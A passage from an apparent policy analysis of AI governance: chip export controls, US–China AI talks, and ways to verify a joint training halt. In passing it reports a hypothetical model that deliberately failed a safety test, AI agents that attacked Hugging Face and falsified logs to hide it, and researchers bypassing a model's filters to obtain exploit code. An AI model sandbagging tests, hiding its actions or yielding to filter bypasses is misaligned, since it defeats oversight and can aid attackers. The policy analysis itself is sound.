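Anthropic's promise to match competitors who can contain the risk comes close to this, but it requires "strong evidence" about every competitor that has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no other company has made a promise in that form. Nobody currently supplies that evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report drawing partly on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI said its own 2026 pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make such choices without knowing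 whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic presumably lacks the same information about OpenAI, so even if both companies were sincere, each would find that its conditions had not been met.

Verification could therefore give considerable value to a conditional promise that would otherwise be worth very little. It would only partly fix the present version of Anthropic's promise, because one careless developer close to the frontier would still release the company from any duty to delay. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Where governments take on that role, it wants them to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom between countries.

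## US export controls on AI chips

Training frontier AI models requires advanced chips, which only a few firms can make. Since October 2022, the United States has used this scarcity to limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. These controls are compulsory, unlike the summit declarations and the frameworks that companies write and can revise themselves. But the United States designed the controls to slow China rather than the whole field, so people who worry about AI takeover disagree about whether the controls reduce that risk.

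### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists goods that exporters may not send to certain countries without a licence. It rejects almost all applications that fall under a "presumption of denial", but may approve those it reviews case by case. Much of the policy on China has involved moving particular chips between these two categories.

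BIS uses performance thresholds to decide which chips need a licence. The October 2022 rule applied to chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, since training a large model takes thousands of them working together. Nvidia, the leading supplier, responded by slowing the links. Its A800 and H800, made for China, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek then used the H800 for its language model.

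In October 2023 BIS adopted two metrics that do not depend on the speed of the links between chips. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length of those operations in bits. Performance density is that total divided by the chip's area. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. It has fewer processor cores but fast memory, which suits it to running models. Any published threshold has this weakness, because manufacturers can see exactly how good a chip they can still sell.

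The controls can work because few firms operate at the critical points of the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's H200, for example, and the most advanced chipmaking tools come from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment. It also negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to align their controls on tools with its own. In December 2024 it extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need.

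### From the A100 to the H200

The table lists the main American decisions on chips for China and the response to each.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences needed for Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia offered the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Licences needed for the A800 and H800 too | Nvidia offered the H20 and two lesser chips |
| April 2025 | Licences needed for the H20 | Nvidia planned new chips for China |
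| July–August 2025 | H20 sales approved, with 15% of proceeds for the US government | Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Beijing restricted imports |
| November 2026 | Licences needed for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms | China promised countermeasures |

The Biden administration's most ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never took effect. It would have exempted the United States and 18 partner countries, capped the total computing power that companies could send to most others, and presumed that license applications for China, Russia and North Korea would be denied. It would also have controlled the weights (trained parameters) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded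 most of it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-best AI chip, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 15 January 2026 requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States for testing. Shipments to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

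The legal basis for the tariff is doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) points out that US law forbids fees connected with export licences and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But it is unclear who could sue, and chip companies have little reason to, since they might lose their licences if they won.

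On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August Beijing admitted the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required the companies to keep most of them outside the mainland.

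According to Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, by November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and roughly 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200 and related licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, which is implausibly cheap, so most of the waiting chips were probably not part of those sales, or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

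On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Kessler's description was out of date by the autumn, but the trade that had replaced the situation it described had already ended. For much of 2026, China restricted imports of H200s more tightly than the US restricted their export to China.

### The position in December 2026

The October 2023 rule barred sales of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies therefore rented time on these chips in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of them.

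The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting remote access to US AI chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

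BIS may not have the power to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. It had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to change that, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered such rentals all along. If a court disagreed, Chinese developers could go back to renting the chips remotely.

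Congress may settle the question. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, three bills were close to becoming law in early December as part of the annual defence bill. The last senator whose approval was needed approved them on 3 December, but neither chamber had yet passed the final package.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access.
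- The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign companies.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported AI chips or check inventories, so that sellers or officials could tell if they had gone to China.

No general chip-location requirement was therefore in force. Even if the last bill passes, it may not put a tracker in every chip. Inspections, companies' own declarations or signals from the chips themselves could satisfy it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, noted that the "periodic" inspections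 in this version need not be random. She is not a lawyer, but her objection is sound, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips.

The industry's trade association called such tracking "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require customers abroad that rent out its chips to install software that can show US auditors where the chips are. The objection that tracking is technically infeasible now looks weak, at least for that kind of software.

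### How far the controls have held China back

The best technical evidence of a leak comes from the published weights of Chinese models. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined these weights for *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training begins, software sets a model's weights to random numbers and divides this work among the chip's processor cores, so the pattern of numbers depends on how many cores the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, have 132 cores, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training alters the numbers but leaves traces of them, so the researchers looked for the core count that would reproduce those traces.

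Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For two of them, the researchers repeated the process on real Blackwell chips and got a match. The method also identified the right hardware for all 24 models used to check it, whose developers had disclosed what they used, according to the Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*.

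The fingerprint shows which chips created the starting numbers, but only suggests that the same kind did the training. It doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwell chips abroad legally at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The results are therefore stronger evidence of access to the chips than of smuggling, and access matters most for capability.

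Unemployment Labs estimated that two of the models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. It had little confidence in its chip counts, which depend on assumptions that nobody can check from the weights. A reported installation for ByteDance in Malaysia is larger, with 36,000 Blackwell chips at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, or about $70,000 per chip.

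The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $70,000 each, that is very roughly 600,000 to 900,000 chips. Some would have gone to customers with no connection to China, and Nvidia expected to sell the chips elsewhere. Still, the forecast suggests that Chinese firms may have been renting advanced computing power in far larger amounts than they were legally importing it. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

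None of these figures gives the total computing power available to either country. A total for China would also have to include smuggled chips, stockpiles and domestic production. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS often signals new controls in advance, which gives Chinese firms time to stockpile. Huawei, the best-known Chinese maker of AI chips, also used other design firms to have its processors made at TSMC, so some of China's "domestic" chips came from Taiwan.

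China's domestic chip production still faces three bottlenecks: high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) and processor manufacturing. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, thinks Congress has the most influence over processor manufacturing, which is the argument for the Match Act. A ban on finished chips may delay China by one generation, but a shortage of chipmaking tools could limit every later generation.

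The gap between US and Chinese models gives only a rough idea of the controls' effect. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models had closed to within four to seven months of the frontier at hacking, although it warned against generalising to other abilities. This apparent failure of the controls may be due to poor enforcement, because one of the two models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, shows signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips. If its developers did use those chips, which the controls were supposed to deny them, its small lag reveals little about how far behind they would have been without them.

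### The case for holding a lead

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead gives American companies time to be cautious. A company that found what Corvane found could stop for months and still be ahead when it resumed if its nearest Chinese rival was two years behind, but if the rival was only weeks behind, the company or the White House would probably choose to continue.

Extra time for alignment research may be especially valuable now. Amodei estimated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. On that schedule, another six months would add a lot to the time available, and would come when researchers had the most relevant models to study.

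Controls might also help produce an agreement. A halt would need the consent of every state at the frontier, so keeping one state behind makes the negotiation simpler. Access to chips would also give China a reason to negotiate, and the United States can offer that only if it has been withholding them. McGuire (2025), who worked on export policy at the White House and State Department, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking tools were among the most powerful instruments the United States had in competition with China. If so, relaxing them would be among the most valuable concessions it could offer.

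The weak point is how long the lead lasts. If the United States pauses for longer than its lead, a country that has made no commitments will overtake it. If the gap in hacking ability is representative, the lead is four to seven months, which is enough time to investigate a model like Corvane's but probably not to solve a hard problem in alignment.

### Mistrust and self-sufficiency

Critics reply that the controls are meant to allow time for an agreement but make one less likely. They argue that the United States will struggle to gain China's trust while trying to keep it technologically behind. Each new restriction also gives China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and once it has one, the United States can no longer threaten it with a shortage. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concluded that the controls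 had made limited progress towards their goals and had clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance.

Events in 2025 and 2026 support much of this. China retaliated by restricting rare-earth magnets and other materials and bringing an antitrust case against Nvidia. When the United States offered the H20 and then the H200, Chinese officials discouraged or restricted purchases, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. China left 600,000 advanced chips in a warehouse, which it would have had less reason to do if it had expected reliable supplies.

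China wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls. In 2014 it adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030, so the controls may have hastened the policy but did not create it. China also kept its import restrictions after the US relaxed its rules, which is evidence that removing the controls would not be enough to restore trust.

In the race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (Δ/*e*), so controls make the leader safer only if they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase the enmity. For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 give a safety level of 0.25. If controls raised the enmity to 1, safety would fall to 0.22 if they also increased the lead by a tenth, but rise to 0.3 if they increased it by half.

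The historical record also gives little support for using the controls as leverage. In July 2025 the United States lifted its licensing requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. It also approved sales of the H20 and H200 chips to China on terms that brought the US government money. The controls clearly had bargaining value, but Washington used it to obtain rare-earth magnets and revenue and got no promise about dangerous AI.

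### Chips that inspectors can count

A third group cares less about who is ahead and values the controls mainly because they could develop into a system for enforcing an agreement that both countries want. Rendall and colleagues warn that rivals can easily misjudge each other's AI, but the hardware is easier to track. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories and consume a lot of electricity. If officials knew where most of the world's advanced chips were, a government that broke an agreement would have trouble hiding the violation.

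Parts of that system are already appearing. The November rule requires suppliers to find out who ultimately uses a large data centre, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The Chip Security Act would add regular information about where chips are. On this view, a tracking duty is worth having even if it doesn't widen the American lead, because officials could not easily tag millions of existing chips after a treaty is signed.

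A location signal does not show whether a chip is training a model or serving customers, so a joint halt would need further checks, which belong with the US–China talks. Fingerprinting is no substitute because it works only after a developer publishes a model's weights, and a developer who knew of the method could presumably generate the starting numbers differently.

The present rules are also lopsided, because they would let American officials locate chips abroad but would give Chinese officials no information about the much larger American data centres that they would want to inspect under a mutual halt. Tracking may also encourage Beijing to buy domestic chips, which no American rule requires anyone to tag. The Chinese regulator had already raised security concerns about the H20. The third argument therefore depends partly on the second, because if controls push China into making most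 of its own chips, the United States will lose its ability to count them unless China agrees to it.

### Whether anyone spent the lead on safety

The controls do not require American developers to use the extra time that a lead over China gives them for alignment research or testing. BIS presented the 2022 and 2023 rules as a way to keep China from chips "critical for military advantage". A lead over China also does little to help one American company be cautious without falling behind, because its closest rivals are other American companies, which can still buy all the chips they can pay for.

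OpenAI slowed some of its work in August 2026, but it did not cite a comfortable lead over China as a reason. The US government could use the lead by making all American developers slow down together, but export controls don't give it the power to do that.

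## Talks between the United States and China

Export controls slow only one country. A halt covering most frontier developers would require the American and Chinese governments to both want it and to have some way of checking on each other. They have talked about AI on and off since 2023, but nothing they have announced limits what either country's developers may build.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

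President Biden met President Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They also restored contacts between their armed forces, many of which China had cut off the year before.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. Both grievances were long-standing, and neither had much to do with people losing control of AI.

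In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific thing the two countries have agreed about AI, and it is relevant to takeover because a misaligned system with the authority to launch missiles would need almost no other source of power. But the two governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to give AI that authority. Neither can inspect the software in the other's command system to check compliance. The statement also covers only authority that a government deliberately gives to AI, not control that an AI gains by breaking into a command network.

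### Beijing and Washington, 2026

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 mainly produced a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI risks to both the May meeting and the one that followed in September, without separating what each contributed. The published details of the agreement date from September.

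On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks outside that mechanism, in Geneva two years earlier.

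Foreign-policy and security officials ran the Geneva talks, whereas Bessent and He, who are in charge now, spend most of their time on tariffs. Both are senior, meet often and can take a problem straight to their presidents, but a dispute over chips or soybeans could end the AI talks as well. As of November, the trade truce between the two countries was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet on the visit announced an AI dialogue between the two countries "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange to be held by November. The countries had also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the fact sheet.

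The Chinese account closely matches the American one. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, describes the same channel, the same exchange on "risks and benefits" and a next round in November. The clearest difference is the name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and maintains that both leaders agreed to use that term for AI, but Caixin calls it the China–US AI dialogue, and Chinese reports of the next summit said Xi talked about "artificial intelligence". The choice of term hardly matters while the two sides are only exchanging views, but a treaty on "super intelligence" could be read as covering every AI product on sale or only systems far beyond human ability.

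The two versions also have the same gaps. Stan noted that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

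### What a working incident channel would need

Suppose one of Corvane's AI agents breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu during a test and shuts the network down. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American servers and have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the US government ordered it. A quick message explaining that the agent was out of control and that Corvane was shutting it down could stop them from retaliating. Preventing that kind of mistake is the best argument for the channel, even if the two countries never agree on anything else about AI.

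Sending that message requires several things that do not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, Corvane could keep an incident to itself, and Washington would be unable to warn Beijing. Corvane might also not know about the incident, because AI agents may try to hide what they do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

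The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

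If an agent broke into a Chinese company's server but did no damage, Triolo's threshold would require an alert and Chan's would not. Neither would cover what Corvane originally found, a model that deliberately failed a test, because nothing had happened outside the company. A channel built on either threshold would therefore warn of an accident already under way, but not of a dangerous model whose training could still be stopped before an accident.

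A lower threshold would catch more, but it would also reveal more to a rival about what American models can do and where their safeguards fail. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Both governments therefore have a reason to set the threshold high.

Someone also has to receive and understand the message, and Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff for this, either in the existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators. For an accident involving nuclear command systems or similar infrastructure, Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought communication should reach both leaders quickly. But staff can't help if their superiors forbid them to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two ministries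 had a line for the purpose.

The receiving government also has to believe what it is told. A state that had attacked a hospital on purpose could use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. To be convincing, an American warning would probably need to include server logs or other evidence that Chinese specialists could examine, and American officials would be reluctant to share that evidence.

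### Shenzhen and the November round

Bessent described American aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel to warn of serious incidents. These offers are useful, and the exchange on testing might help with a model like Corvane's if it covered ways to spot deliberate failure on tests. But Bessent spoke of managing risks while competing, and did not offer to slow down.

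Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump's position had shifted somewhat since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails.

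The next day Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report of the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

By Bessent's account, the understanding is much broader than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It is also much less secure, because it was not put in writing as the Lima promise was. Both governments included that promise in their written accounts of the meeting, but no written statement after the talks included the Shenzhen understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that the countries should keep AI under human control but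 did not mention military limits, as the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz pointed out.

Even a written version would need to define human involvement. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces wanted AI so they could decide faster than their opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target is involved but doesn't have the kind of control that would hinder a takeover. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

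The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the November round of the dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report published beforehand, dated that round to 27 November and described officials settling its agenda and participants through the trade mechanism. On the 24th, Caixin still described the round as forthcoming. It is unclear whether it took place, and no outcome is known.

The trade agenda could also affect the talks. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the United States announced its restrictions on renting advanced chips abroad. China's Commerce Ministry complained that these violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Yet it then extended its suspension of export curbs on several critical minerals, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of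 growing risks for American firms* reported that by early December the governments were quarrelling again, over an American warning about doing business in China, but that Trump and Xi still expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Neither government has offered to slow down

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to international regulation of AI, although he conceded that the technology had some bad elements and that people had to watch it. Bessent argued after the summit that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. A joint halt would require the United States to give up that lead, at least for a time.

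China's statements are warmer towards cooperation, but they contain no offer to stop either. Xi told Trump that they should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A week earlier, an editorial in the state-run China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), argued for putting cooperation first and keeping competition within bounds. It also accused the United States of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting exports of technology to China.

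Beijing has proposed limits of its own, including export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Such controls would limit who gets a dangerous tool, but Chinese developers could keep making it more capable.

Chris McGuire, the former White House official who defended the chip controls before Congress, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship now allows. He believes the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. This resembles the case in Roussel and colleagues' game where the country behind races even if the country ahead pauses.

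Even without commitments, talks could change how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be and what it expects the other to do. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. A mutual pause would become more plausible if Chinese officials became convinced that American officials really feared losing control of AI and weren't using that fear as an excuse to keep China behind, but convincing them will take more than one round of talks.

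Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin commentary, wants the dialogue to address next what developers must do before they release a system. This is more modest than a halt and perhaps a better place to start. Each country could impose such duties on its own companies and would gain something from the other's precautions even without inspectors.

### What a joint halt would have to detect

A halt needs a rule that inspectors can apply. The most practical rule limits the number of operations in a training run, because large runs need a lot of hardware for a long time. The two countries could, for example, ban new runs above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Biden administration in 2023 required developers to report a run. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.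 The table shows what a secret project would need on these assumptions.

| H100 chips | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 10.6 years | 1 megawatt |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |

The American rule on overseas data centres begins to apply at 750 chips. A site of that size is no threat by itself, but fourteen working together could finish a forbidden run in about nine months if the project could link them well enough. Inspections every three months would be too infrequent, because a developer with 100,000 chips could start and finish a forbidden run between two visits (bottom row).

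The rule would also have to change over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, and the developer could train it legally. Much of the research behind such improvements needs few chips, so inspectors would be unlikely to detect it.

### How each country could check the other

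Inspectors could count a country's advanced chips by starting with the records of the few factories that make them, tracing each chip to its owner by serial number, and visiting a sample to check that the chips are where their owners claim. The count would show how much computing power the country has, and a large shortfall would suggest a hidden site. Like a location signal, it would not show what the chips are doing.

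Parts of this method are closer to use than those of any other, because of American export rules and Nvidia's new auditing software. But the count would be incomplete from the start. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that smuggling would supply 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times. If China's total were equivalent to a million H100s (a hypothetical figure), the smuggled share would be equivalent to 70,000, enough to exceed the limit in about six weeks.

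Chips made in China are a larger problem for American inspectors. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News. A full count of chips would need American inspectors in Chinese factories, and presumably Chinese inspectors with equivalent access to Nvidia's supply chain.

Inspectors in a data centre can look for the fast links between chips that large training runs need. A small group of chips can answer a customer's question alone, so under a halt on large training runs, owners could remove the links between groups and inspectors could check that they stayed removed. However, a growing share of training consists of a model attempting tasks and learning from the results. Most of that work looks like serving customers, so the two are becoming harder to tell apart.

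A stronger check would have the operator keep a record of what its chips did. Inspectors would pick moments at random and rerun the work done then on a machine both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched the record. Even if they checked only one hour in a thousand, a forbidden run lasting 90 days would have an 88% chance of including at least one checked hour. This assumes that a check always exposes a violation, that the records cover every chip, and that inspectors know the site exists.

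Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre with existing technology, but they would need new technology to check a rival's secret work by rerunning it. The equipment would have to convince the inspectors without revealing the model's weights or the company's methods, and each government would have to be confident that the other hadn't tampered with it. Nobody has yet used such a system to police an agreement between states. Political agreement on inspections may be easier than it looks, since both countries already admit international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it would be much harder to get inspectors into a data centre that also does military work.

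A site that draws 140 megawatts is hard to hide because it needs a large grid connection or its own generators, and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Each country can look for these without the other's permission, so monitoring power is the method most ready for use. It works poorly for small sites, because one megawatt is a normal load for an industrial building.

Power use can also give some idea of what a known site is doing. In a big training run, thousands of chips work and pause together, so power use rises and falls sharply. When a site is serving customers, its power use follows the time of day. But operators already smooth out the sharp swings to protect their equipment and the grid, and one that wanted to cheat could do the same to hide a training run. Power readings might therefore justify an inspection, but they would rarely prove a violation.

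Whistleblowers can reveal things that no instrument can measure, such as the purpose of a computing run or the location of an undeclared building. A large secret project would need hundreds of staff, any one of whom could expose it. But a lack of reports would not prove that no such project exists, because the staff may be loyal or frightened.

Relying on staff to reveal violations is the least balanced verification method between the two countries. American companies have some internal reporting channels, and their former employees often speak to journalists. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret training run would risk prosecution for revealing state secrets, and an American on a classified project would face a similar risk. A treaty could require both governments to protect people who report violations to a joint body, and to let inspectors interview staff in private. Neither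 government has proposed this, and an engineer might reasonably doubt that the protection would outlast the treaty.

The four methods are stronger together, but their failures are not independent. If they were, and each method had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape all four only about 6% of the time. But a hidden site full of smuggled chips would evade both the chip count and the inspectors, leaving only power monitoring and whistleblowers to detect it. The two governments could start working on this weakness now by testing the methods on a few civilian data centres in each country before they agree to halt anything. If they wait until they want a halt, they will have to build the system in an emergency, while each side suspects the other of using the delay to finish its training runs.

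## What governments can order a developer to stop

A halt agreed between the United States and China would achieve little if either government could not make its own developers obey it. The closest the United States has come to a compulsory halt was in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The department relied on export law, which Congress wrote for other purposes. Fable 5, the publicly available model of the two, returned within three weeks.

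### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong filters against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of approved organisations to use in defending computer systems.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, even those who worked for Anthropic. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it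 disabled both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, which found the same vulnerabilities. All eight that it tried could also write the same code, including a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the order could not have kept this ability from foreign hackers.

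The order was about safety in one sense, since officials feared that people would use the model for hacking. Restricting foreign access was the legal means of acting on that fear. Nobody claimed that the model was pursuing its own goals, so the case provides little evidence of how officials would respond to a misaligned system.

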